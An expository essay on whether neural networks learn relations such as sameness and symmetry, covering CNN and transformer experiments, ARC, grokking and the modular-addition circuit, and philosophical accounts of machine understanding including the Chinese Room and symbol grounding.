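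A small example shows why templates are not enough. Suppose a program describes each picture by the number of triangles, circles, stars and crescents in it. It has two training pictures: a pair of triangles, (2, 0, 0, 0), with the label "same", and a triangle with a circle, (1, 1, 0, 0), with the label "different". The test picture shows two stars, (0, 0, 2, 0). Its distance from the first training picture is √(4 + 4), or about 2.83, and its distance from the second is √(1 + 1 + 4), or about 2.45. A program that copies the label of the nearest training picture will therefore answer "different". It will say the same about any other pair of new shapes, so it will be right about a star and a crescent only by luck. To get both right, it has to compare the two shapes in the test picture with each other. (This kind of sameness is a much simpler matter than two thoughts having the same content.)

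### Symmetry and counting

In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, Yan and Zhou (2017) took a CNN pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 8,000 pictures of random polygons, half of them symmetrical. The network classified 99.9 per cent of new polygons correctly. Then they altered the training pictures just enough to reverse the correct labels, for example by erasing part of one half of a symmetrical picture. Accuracy fell to 81.3 per cent, and every error was an asymmetrical picture classified as symmetrical.

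They added the altered pictures to the training set, retrained the network and devised harder alterations. After four rounds and 40,000 training pictures, the network made no errors on arrangements of star and flower shapes that it had not been trained on. On the hardest altered pictures it scored 99.6 per cent, missing only some small asymmetries.

Thirteen of the 15 people who took a similar test learned the rule, after seeing between 24 and 300 examples. The other two never did, and guessed at properties such as roundness. The network needed roughly 130 to 1,700 times as many examples as the successful people, not counting its ImageNet training or the years people had spent looking at faces and animals. Yan and Zhou conclude that the network had not grasped symmetry. That conclusion seems harsh, since people also missed small asymmetries when they hurried.

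Their other tasks provide better evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

| Task | Familiar shapes | New shapes | Larger shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every shape in the picture symmetrical? | 98.4 | 56.6 | 97.5 |
| Are there three objects? (trained on balls) | 99.98 | 95.6 | 62.5 |
| Are there three objects? (trained on three kinds of shape) | 99.98 | 99.95 | 88.6 |
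| Is there one kind of shape or two? | 99.98 | 73.7 | 86.6 |

The network trained on balls cannot have relied only on the total area they covered. The training balls were 20 to 30 pixels wide, so two of the largest cover about 1,414 pixels, while three of the smallest cover only 942. The network probably learned to detect balls, but only of roughly the sizes in its training set. Weight sharing lets a filter find a ball anywhere in the picture, but does not help it find balls of other sizes.

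For the task with one or two kinds of shape, Yan and Zhou also trained a network on small and large shapes and tested it on sizes in between. It still scored only 72.8 per cent. Someone who understood what makes two shapes the same kind would not need to practise on each size.

### Why sameness is harder than position

*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) tested CNNs on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems with simple black outlines on white. Some problems depend on whether shapes are identical, others on where they are. The researchers trained nine CNNs with two, four or six convolutional layers on every problem, and took the best result for each problem. The networks did worse on all the problems about sameness than on those about position. In the hardest problem, one shape had to be the mirror image of the other.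 People learned this rule from about six examples on average, but the best network was not clearly above chance after a million examples.

People do not seem to find sameness harder in general, according to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a review of this work. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* confirmed the difference between the two kinds of problem for CNNs and found that people's brain activity differed between them too. People may therefore use extra processes, such as attention and working memory, to judge sameness.

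The pictures in the 23 problems differ in many ways, so Ricci and colleagues ran a second experiment in which both tasks used the same pictures. Each picture contained square patterns of random black and white pixels. One task was to classify the arrangement of the patterns as horizontal or vertical, and the other was to decide whether any two patterns were identical. A four-layer CNN learned the arrangement task almost at once. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the training runs on the sameness task never rose above chance. Making the patterns larger had little effect.

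This is informative, because a square pattern $m$ pixels wide can take $2^{m^2}$ forms. Going from three pixels to seven raises the number from 512 to about 560 trillion, which should have ruined a network that memorised patterns. The size of the picture affects something else. In a picture $n$ pixels wide, the number of ways in which two patterns can lie relative to each other without overlapping is

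$$N=\frac{(2(n-m)+1)^2-(2m-1)^2}{2}$$

With patterns four pixels wide, this is 6,360 for a picture 60 pixels wide and 62,280 for one 180 pixels wide.

Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters with positive weights over one region and negative weights over another. Suppose that two strips of four pixels, $a$ and $b$, lie under such a filter. Its output is

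$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

If the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and every pixel is 0 or 1, the output is zero only when the strips are identical. For example, the strips 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0 give 9 − 6 = 3. The filter works even for strips that never occurred in training, so it does more than match stored appearances. But it works only when the second strip is at the right distance and direction from the first, so the network needs other filters for other arrangements.

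The same three researchers later found that the difficulty disappeared when a network received each pattern through a separate channel. A CNN can evidently compare two objects if something else picks them out.

Other researchers cited the 2018 results as showing that networks without feedback could not learn sameness at all. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Christina Funke and colleagues discuss this claim and raise accuracy above 90 per cent by using a CNN with 50 layers instead of six. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* cites results above 99 per cent for deep CNNs on the basic same-different problem, while the shallower AlexNet did no better than chance. Deep CNNs often have connections that skip layers, but *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural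 networks* (2021) found that these made only a marginal difference.

The format of the input matters as well. The review describes a method that solved many of the sameness problems with only 20 training images, after a Fourier transform had converted each picture into a sum of waves. If a wave $k$ has strength $|F(k)|$ in a picture of one shape, adding an identical shape at a displacement $d$ changes the strength to

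$$2\,|F(k)|\,\left|\cos\frac{k\cdot d}{2}\right|$$

Some waves cancel completely, which leaves regular stripes in the transformed picture whatever the shape is. The transform turns a relation between distant objects into something like a texture, and CNNs are good at detecting textures.

### Transfer to new shapes

A network that accurately sorts one kind of drawing into "same" and "different" has not necessarily learned the general relation. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained a 50-layer CNN on 28,000 pictures of random outlines, then tested it on nine new sets. Their score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a randomly chosen "different" one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was above 0.9 for new outlines of the original kind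 and at least 0.8 for three sets of similar outlines, but 0.7 or lower for filled shapes, randomly coloured outlines, arrows and bent lines. Changing the colour of the outline would make little difference to someone who understood the task.

Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all the sets but one and tested them on the remaining set. Results improved, but every network, including a relation network, still did poorly on the bent lines. The relation network, which compares every position in its final feature maps with every other, did well on most of the other sets. Puebla and Bowers conclude that same-different relations are beyond current deep CNNs.

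The bent lines and arrows may also test how finely a network distinguishes shapes. In most of the sets, two different shapes are plainly unlike each other, but two different bent lines are in effect mirror images, and two different arrows have the same parts with the heads reversed. A network could fail on these two sets because its standard of sameness is too coarse, even if it can apply that standard to all kinds of shape. In a Nautilus article, Puebla thought it very unlikely that CNNs would solve the problem by themselves, whereas Funke warned against claiming that they cannot learn the concept.

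Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, gave her caution some support. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, training each from scratch, from ImageNet weights and from CLIP weights. Trained from scratch, both stayed at chance on random squiggles. Starting from CLIP weights, both compared new shapes of the kind in their 6,400 training pictures almost perfectly. The table shows their average accuracy on the three kinds of object missing from those pictures.

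| Objects in the training pictures | CLIP's ResNet-50 | CLIP's vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9 | 97.8 |
| Handwritten characters | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| Photographs of objects | 67.6 | 72.6 |

The transformer has the best result, but the CNN did better in two of the four rows. The choice of training objects mattered at least as much as the architecture. When the objects have colours, a network can learn to compare those instead of shapes, so colour can be a shortcut for judging a relation as well as for recognising an object. After training on coloured shapes, the transformer called 89 per cent of pairs "same" if they matched in colour and texture but not in shape, compared with 2 per cent after training on the same shapes in grey.

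Tartaglini and colleagues also tested the networks on realistic pictures of objects on a table, where lighting and rotation could make two identical objects differ in every pixel. The CLIP transformers scored 80 to 90 per cent on these pictures without further training, but the CLIP CNNs did not generalise reliably.

### Inside the comparison

These scores do not show how the transformers make the comparison. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) traced how information moves between image patches in a CLIP transformer trained to judge sameness. The network first represents each object, then compares the representations. In the early layers, patches mostly take information from other patches of the same object, and this peaks at layer 3. Information from the other object becomes more important later and peaks at layer 6.

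To test the first stage, the researchers took a picture of two objects that differed only in colour. They replaced the part of the network's activity that encoded one object's colour with the corresponding part from another picture, so that the encoded colours matched. This could change the network's answer from "different" to "same". They could also alter the encoded colour without disturbing the encoded shape.

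In another test, both objects had the same artificial colour code. The network often recognised the match when the code was the sum of codes from real pictures, but not when it consisted of random numbers. A fully general comparison would accept any two identical codes, so the network's comparison is less abstract than a symbol for "same" in a computer program. That seems a small defect, though, because pictures may never produce the random codes.

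Lepori and colleagues also used a harder task in which a picture contains two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. A network has to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgements. Children under six find this difficult. Transformers from CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 97 per cent. In the CLIP model, comparison between the pairs peaked after comparison within them, as would be expected if the model judged each pair first and then compared those judgements.

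### The same CNNs with different training

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to small CNNs like those that had failed in 2018. They used the original outlines and the nine sets from Puebla and Bowers, and with ordinary training most results were again at chance. Then they kept the networks and the training pictures but changed the algorithm to meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that make new tasks easy to learn. For each kind of shape $t$, the program takes a step from the starting weights $\theta$ and measures the loss after the step:

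$$\phi_t=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_t(\theta),\qquad L_{\text{meta}}=\sum_t L_t(\phi_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The program uses four to ten practice pictures to compute the step and three others to compute the loss after it. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total loss. A starting point that suits only arrows will leave a high loss for polygons, so this adjustment tends to produce weights that capture what the tasks have in common.

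A six-layer CNN trained this way was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten kinds. When the researchers left one kind out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95 per cent or higher for seven of the ten. Accuracy was lower for arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes, but it was above chance even for bent lines.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the architecture prevents CNNs from learning a general relation. However, Gupta and colleagues apparently also trained their network on a few labelled pictures of the new kind before each test, whereas Puebla and Bowers did not. Gupta and colleagues therefore show that a CNN can very quickly adapt how it judges sameness, a slightly weaker result than showing that it can apply one fixed rule to every kind of picture.

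### Inferring a new rule

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the relation and trained the network to detect it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle usually has two to four demonstrations, in which a rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right.

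Suppose each number stands for a colour, with 0 as the background. One demonstration turns 3, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 3, and another turns 5, 5, 0 into 0, 5, 5. The rule could be to reflect the row or to push the coloured cells to the right. For the new row 0, 7, 2, reflection gives 2, 7, 0, whereas pushing changes nothing. A third demonstration that turns 4, 0, 6 into 6, 0, 4 would rule out pushing. The solver has to find a rule that fits all the demonstrations and prefer it to stranger rules that also fit.

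Most programs for ARC treat the grids as text. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) used only image networks, trained from scratch on 400 puzzles with many additional examples of each. For every new puzzle, they trained the network further on the demonstrations and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. They then placed the new grid on a larger canvas in 510 different ways and submitted the network's two most common answers.

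On the first version of the corpus, ARC-1, a vision transformer solved 54.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. The best CNN solved 48.3 per cent, so convolution does not prevent a network from inferring rules of this kind. A combination of the two architectures solved 60.4 per cent, close to the reported human average of 60.2, though the best human score is 98. On the harder ARC-2, the combination solved only 11.1 per cent. The researchers supplied some of the necessary knowledge themselves. For example, they resized the grids at random during training, which taught the network that a rule does not depend on size. This alone raised the transformer's score by 6.2 percentage points.

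Some language-based systems had scored higher by November 2025. The best that Hu and colleagues list, built on the language model Grok 4, solved 79.6 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-1 and 29.4 per cent of those in ARC-2, and they noted that newer models might soon do better. Systems built on learned models can therefore infer most of the rules in ARC-1. But large language models are transformers trained on vast amounts of text, so their scores do not show what a CNN could learn from pictures.

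### Architecture, training and the remaining errors

Architecture explains some of the early failures. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a two-layer CNN stayed at chance on most kinds of shape even with meta-learning, while six layers were enough. With ordinary training, networks seem to need many more layers. A transformer can relate distant patches directly, which may also help explain why only the transformers succeeded with the objects on the table, although Tartaglini and colleagues' transformer also had almost four times as many parameters as their CNN.

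Most of the failures to transfer came from training. Gupta and colleagues overcame many of them without changing the architecture or the training pictures, so the training algorithm must have caused those. Others came from the training pictures, as when a transformer trained on coloured shapes learned to ignore outlines. Errors on unfamiliar sizes come from both the architecture and the training pictures. Neither convolution nor a vision transformer has much built-in tolerance to changes in size, so the network has to learn it from the training pictures, and a gap between the sizes in those pictures can be enough to cause errors.

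CNNs still have difficulty with subtle differences, such as the direction of an arrow. Position can also be hard outside simple drawings, even for much larger models. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a GPT model judged 66 of 100 picture-caption pairs correctly in a test of spatial relations, and 77 when it had to verify its answers. With only 100 pairs, either figure could easily be five points too high or too low. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) suggests that suitable training can help. Small transformers learned to describe scenes of three objects even when those objects had never appeared with others in training, although the best one with a single image layer reached only 56 per cent on a strict measure.

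The largest remaining difference is in the number of examples needed. Infants under a year old can generalise sameness from fewer than ten, whereas the best transformer in Tartaglini and colleagues' experiments needed 6,400 pictures after CLIP's training on 400 million. But an infant's brain already has structure at birth. Yan and Zhou mention that people may be hard-wired to notice symmetry because it is so common in nature, and the same could be true of sameness. If evolution provided part of the ability, the number of examples an infant needs does not measure how much experience it takes to learn the relation from scratch.

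## What understanding requires beyond correct answers

A network that judges sameness correctly for unfamiliar kinds of shape has learned more than a list of examples. Whether it understands sameness depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some look only at what a system can do, others at how it does it or whether it is conscious. Researchers have worked out almost the entire mechanism inside a few small networks, so some of these accounts can be checked against a known case.

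### Understanding in a network and by means of one

A scientist can understand something by using a model that understands nothing. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine of wheels and pulleys that predicted tides. The machine didn't understand tides, but someone who watched its wheels for the moon and the sun move in and out of step could learn why some high tides are higher than others. A network might also understand something about proteins that no biologist manages to extract from it.

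In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish understanding in a model from what people can understand with it. Following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, they add that what people can understand with a model depends partly on how much the model itself understands. Sullivan calls the main obstacle "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. Suppose a CNN detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, but nobody knows whether it responds to the blood vessels or to the make of the camera. Doctors can learn little about the disease from it, even if engineers have described every unit. The rest of this discussion is about understanding in the network.

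### What four accounts ask of an image classifier

The least demanding account treats understanding as a reliable ability. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately minimal version that machines could satisfy. On this version, a system understands a property of a target if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, can derive predictions from that model, and has stable "bridge principles" that connect the model to the target. For an image classifier, these principles include the camera that turns light into pixel values and the list that names each output unit. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees and doesn't require words, so an athlete who catches a ball has some understanding of its path.

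The condition about memorising rules out Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981 that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. An image classifier cannot store an answer for every possible picture. The number of possible colour pictures 224 pixels square has about 362,500 digits, and AlexNet has only 60 million adjustable numbers. Its answer to a new picture must therefore come from some regularity, though perhaps the wrong one. The X-ray network that relied on a hospital's mark, for instance, tracked hospitals rather than pneumonia. On this account, many image classifiers understand some visual properties of cats, to a degree that depends on how widely they succeed.

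Many philosophers think understanding also requires grasping how things are connected, especially how one explains another. A person who understands fire engines knows that the ladder is for reaching high windows, and can work out that a town of bungalows may not need a ladder. An image classifier can answer a narrow range of what-if questions, because we can change the fire engine in a picture to green and see whether the label changes. But its training never depended on what ladders are for, so it probably understands very little about fire engines in this sense. Moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, also seems to be explanatory in this way.

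A third account equates understanding with unification. Philip Kitcher argued that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning, as Newton's laws do for cannonballs, planets and tides. Ioannis Votsis adds that in a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the other parts, and he calls a theory that merely lists separate facts "monstrous". On this account, whether a classifier understands depends on how it produces its labels. A network that uses the same wheel detector for "car", "bicycle" and "cart" has unified those categories a little, while one that has a separate set of units for every typical photograph of a car has not, even if its labels are just as accurate.

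Some philosophers think that understanding also involves consciousness. David Bourget has argued, roughly, that we cannot fully grasp a claim without a conscious experience of its content. No score on test pictures could show that a classifier has such an experience, and hardly anyone believes that a CNN does. If the account is right, CNNs almost certainly do not understand. But people can feel that they understand something when they do not, as they discover when they try to draw the frame and chain of a bicycle. A defender of the account can distinguish a real grasp from a mere feeling of it, but that distinction seems to depend on what the person can explain or do, which are the criteria that the other accounts use.

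### From memorised sums to rotations

The clearest case of a network that moves from memorising to something more is a small transformer, rather than a CNN, trained on modular addition. To add two numbers modulo 12, add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 12, as on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about which number comes after which.

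In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on part of a table of sums or similar operations and tested them on the rest. In a run on division modulo 97, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000 steps, but reached near-perfect accuracy on the remaining questions after almost a million. Beckmann and Queloz recount that one of the researchers discovered this delayed improvement after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The researchers called it grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel.

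To find out what had changed, Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by rotating.

The method is easiest to follow on a clock face. The number 10 is a rotation of 300 degrees from the top, and 5 is a rotation of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

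$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. The identities combine these into 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then compares this position with every possible answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as checking whether rotating back by each answer's angle returns to the start. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle that remains, so 3 o'clock, which leaves an angle of zero, gets the highest possible score, 1.

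The trouble is that 2 and 4 o'clock both get 0.87, which is not much lower. A second hand that moves five hours for every step of one solves this, because it gives the correct answer 1 and its neighbours −0.87. When the two scores are added, the correct answer has 2, its neighbours have 0, and no wrong answer has more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such hands. Its score for answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ is approximately

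$$s_c=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each hand. A hand with $k=14$ goes round 14 times as the numbers run from 0 to 113.

Few claims about what a network computes are as well supported as this one. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the scores, performance fell to chance, and when they removed everything else, it improved slightly. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

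The same analysis shows when the change took place. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, removing the five frequencies didn't harm the network's answers on the training pairs, so it must have been memorising them. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies harmed those answers more and more. The network was shifting towards the general method even for pairs it already got right, while its performance on new pairs hardly improved. Test accuracy jumped only when the network later discarded what it had memorised. A system can evidently have most of a general method while its test score is still low, and it can also score highly by relying on a shortcut instead.

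Some networks form a different circuit, nicknamed "pizza", which averages the two positions instead of adding the angles as the "clock" above does. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 5 lies on the line through the centre from half past one to half past seven. So does the midpoint of every other pair whose sum is 3 modulo 12, such as 1 and 2. The line therefore identifies the answer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits carry out one more abstract procedure. Each unit responds when the answer falls within a certain group of numbers, and only the answer belongs to all the groups. In the same way, 3 is the only number on the clock that leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. If they are right, how similar the networks' methods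 are depends on how abstractly one describes them.

The trained network easily meets the ability account for sums modulo 113, and it is a very good case of unification. A list of the answers to its training questions would take about 26,000 bits, at $\log_2 113$ or 6.8 bits each, while a few hundred bits of program can state the rule for the whole table. Freeborn uses this idea of compression to define memorising. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ if

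$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D)$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest code. A memorised table saves nothing, because its length grows with the number of examples. But the explanatory account asks for more than a short rule. A pupil may carry digits correctly in every sum without knowing why carrying works, and nothing in the rotation circuit corresponds to knowing why rotations give the right remainder.

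### Why patchwork may be the default

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn generalises from this case, arguing that networks by default understand their subjects in disconnected pieces, each of which works for some of the inputs. On this view, a network can reach a unified understanding, but usually only if its training favours simpler solutions and the subject has a simple regularity.

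He starts from the fact that a large network can fit the same training data in many ways. A network with rectifiers computes a surface made of flat pieces, like a geodesic dome, and such a surface can follow a sphere very closely without encoding its symmetry. Gradient descent makes small local improvements, so it tends to find a patchwork before it finds a general rule. Once the patchwork gives the right answer for every training example, the loss is low and further training does little to change it. Similarly, a student who has memorised enough sums to pass the test has no incentive to learn to add.

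In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the incentive came from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\text{(the usual step)}$$

With the settings used, each weight shrank by 0.1% per step unless training restored it. The rotation circuit needs smaller weights in total than memorising the answers does, so weight decay favoured the circuit.

The evidence that networks need this pressure is mixed. Freeborn writes that without weight decay the network would stay in the memorising phase indefinitely, and cites Power and colleagues. But they used no weight decay in their most famous run, which took nearly a million steps to generalise. They found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other techniques they tried. Nanda and colleagues' results support Freeborn better, because their networks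 did not generalise without weight decay or some other technique that discourages complicated solutions.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced some of these failures to a rounding error. After a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the loss by scaling up its scores, which doesn't change any answer. If the correct score exceeds a competitor's by 20, the competitor's term in the softmax sum is only about two billionths of the correct one, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away when adding the two. The loss becomes exactly zero, and the useful part of the learning signal disappears. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalised without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially.

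Weight decay is therefore not necessary, though it makes a large difference, and too much of it is harmful. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a very small network learned addition modulo 10 in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, in 90 per cent with a moderate amount, and in none with ten times that amount. A defender of Freeborn's thesis could say that gradient descent itself has some tendency towards simplicity, which the rounding error had blocked. That is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because the pressure towards simplicity no longer has to be something an engineer adds.

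Memorising also does not always come first. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, accuracy on training and test pairs improved together. Prieto and colleagues got the same result by replacing each number's separate input with a random code of 14 binary digits, which made memorising harder. At least for the kind of network they tested, this result counts against Freeborn's tentative suggestion that separate symbols help a network find the rule by preserving the structure of the subject.

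His thesis does explain why large language models can be worse at arithmetic than a tiny transformer trained on nothing else. A 2025 study he cites, by Nikankin and colleagues, found that the large models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics", such as units that respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Arithmetic is a small part of predicting text, and rough rules are usually good enough for it.

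The thesis fits some of the evidence on image networks well. Weight sharing imposes a little unification on a CNN from the start, across positions but not sizes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image tasks in *Omnigrok*, so it is not restricted to transformers or arithmetic. But late generalisation on images does not by itself show that a network has found a compact rule like rotation.

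There may be no such rule for cats or chairs. If only overlapping resemblances hold such categories together, as Buckner thinks, then a person's knowledge of chairs is also somewhat piecemeal, and it would be unfair to say that a network fails to understand chairs because its knowledge lacks a unity the category doesn't have. A better objection is that the network's pieces of knowledge are often the wrong ones, or do not support each other where they should, as when it recognises a sofa from one side but not from another.

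### Indicators and tiers of understanding

If understanding comes in degrees and kinds, several measures of it would help. In *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, Tamir and Shech (2023) take three indicators of understanding from the philosophical literature: robust and reliable performance, task-relevant information, and well-structured representation. They accept that present networks lack the mental activity of beings with minds, so they are not asking whether networks consciously grasp anything.

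A system can do well on one indicator and badly on another, which a single score for understanding would hide. The pixels of a photograph, for example, contain the relevant information but are not a well-structured representation of it. The X-ray network performed reliably within its two hospitals but used information irrelevant to the disease. The modular-addition network had a fairly well-structured representation shortly before its test accuracy jumped, when it still failed on most new pairs.

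Beckmann and Queloz instead distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each connecting more than the one below it. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. Their main example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. The feature's strongest responses are specific to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

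At the next tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects its concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the highest tier, principled understanding, the model replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them, as the modular-addition network did. The tiers can coexist in a model that also relies on crude statistical tricks, so the useful question is which mechanism produced a given answer.

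The evidence for concepts is almost as good in vision networks as in language models. CLIP's spider unit responds to the written word as well as to pictures, so it connects different appearances as the first tier requires. Features in networks trained only on labelled pictures, such as the dog-head unit in InceptionV1, cover a narrower range of appearances.

An ordinary image classifier cannot reach the second tier in full, because it processes one picture at a time and has no record of what came before. Networks trained on sequences can do better. Freeborn describes an experiment by Li and colleagues with a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it the board, but a separate network could still identify what was on each square from the transformer's internal activity, with an error rate as low as about 2 per cent. When the researchers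 altered this activity to encode a different position, the predicted moves changed to ones legal in that position.

For vision, the closest evidence comes from models trained on video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a vision transformer from Meta that is trained to predict the representation of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. The test adapts a method that psychologists use with infants, who look longer at events that should be impossible. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. They measured surprise as the distance between the representation the model predicted and the one it computed from the actual frames. On one standard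 set of pairs, surprise was higher for the impossible video about 98 per cent of the time. Models that predicted pixels and large language models that could process video were both much closer to chance.

This is good evidence that a vision network can keep track of an object hidden from view, which comes close to the second tier. It is weaker evidence for the third. A model might predict that a ball will reappear because balls in its training videos usually did, without having learned a general principle that objects persist. On IntPhys 2 (2025), a harder benchmark from Meta with more complex artificial scenes, most models performed at about chance, while people were nearly perfect. That pattern fits Freeborn's patchwork better than it fits a compact principle. Nobody found a circuit for persistence inside V-JEPA comparable to the rotation circuit, so we know little about how the model succeeds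 even on the easier test.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's objection, from 1980, would apply even if a network reached the highest tier. Imagine someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which turn out to be excellent answers. The person in the room does what a computer does when it runs a program, and still understands no Chinese. In a later version, Searle set out the argument in premises:

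1. A program consists of formal operations on symbols, which depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not sufficient by themselves for content.
4. So running a program is not sufficient by itself for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise, and it is easy to adapt to AlexNet. Someone sits in the room with a list of 60 million weights and receives a page of numbers, one for each pixel. After many lifetimes of multiplying and adding, this person passes out the number 281, and somebody outside looks it up and reads "tabby cat". The person inside need not know that the numbers came from a picture.

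Nanda and colleagues' findings about the network's internal organisation refute the objection that it only looks up stored answers, but they do not answer Searle's objection. He could accept all of the findings, because rotating positions on a circle is as formal as looking up an answer in a table.

According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work in their head. The system would then be entirely inside the person, who would still not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because the person would be running a process with its own memory and abilities, without access to what its states were about. The person's failure to notice any understanding is therefore poor evidence that there is none, just as a single neuron can't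 detect that its owner understands Chinese. The systems reply doesn't show that the system understands. It shows only that the person's lack of understanding doesn't imply that the system lacks it too, which removes the main support for the third premise.

In the more ambitious robot reply, the computer controls a robot with cameras and arms, so that the symbol for "hamburger" is connected to seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera only sends more numbers into the room, and the person there would not know what they were. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has stopped claiming that formal operations are enough. That seems right, but this concession does little to weaken the case for neural networks, because a network that receives light through a camera is more than a program, and Searle's argument is only about what a program can do by itself.

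### Grounding and permuted labels

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never learns what any of them refer to. A symbol is grounded if its connection to the world makes it mean something to the system itself, without an outside interpreter.

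In Harnad's solution, a system first forms copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which are enough to tell two things apart. It then learns to pick out the features shared by members of a category, such as horses, and the name of the category becomes an elementary symbol. Further symbols can be grounded by combining these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and recognise the first one they see. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features that connect names to sensory patterns. A CNN trained on photographs looks very much like the component he had in mind, though it lacks the system for combining symbols he wanted to build on top.

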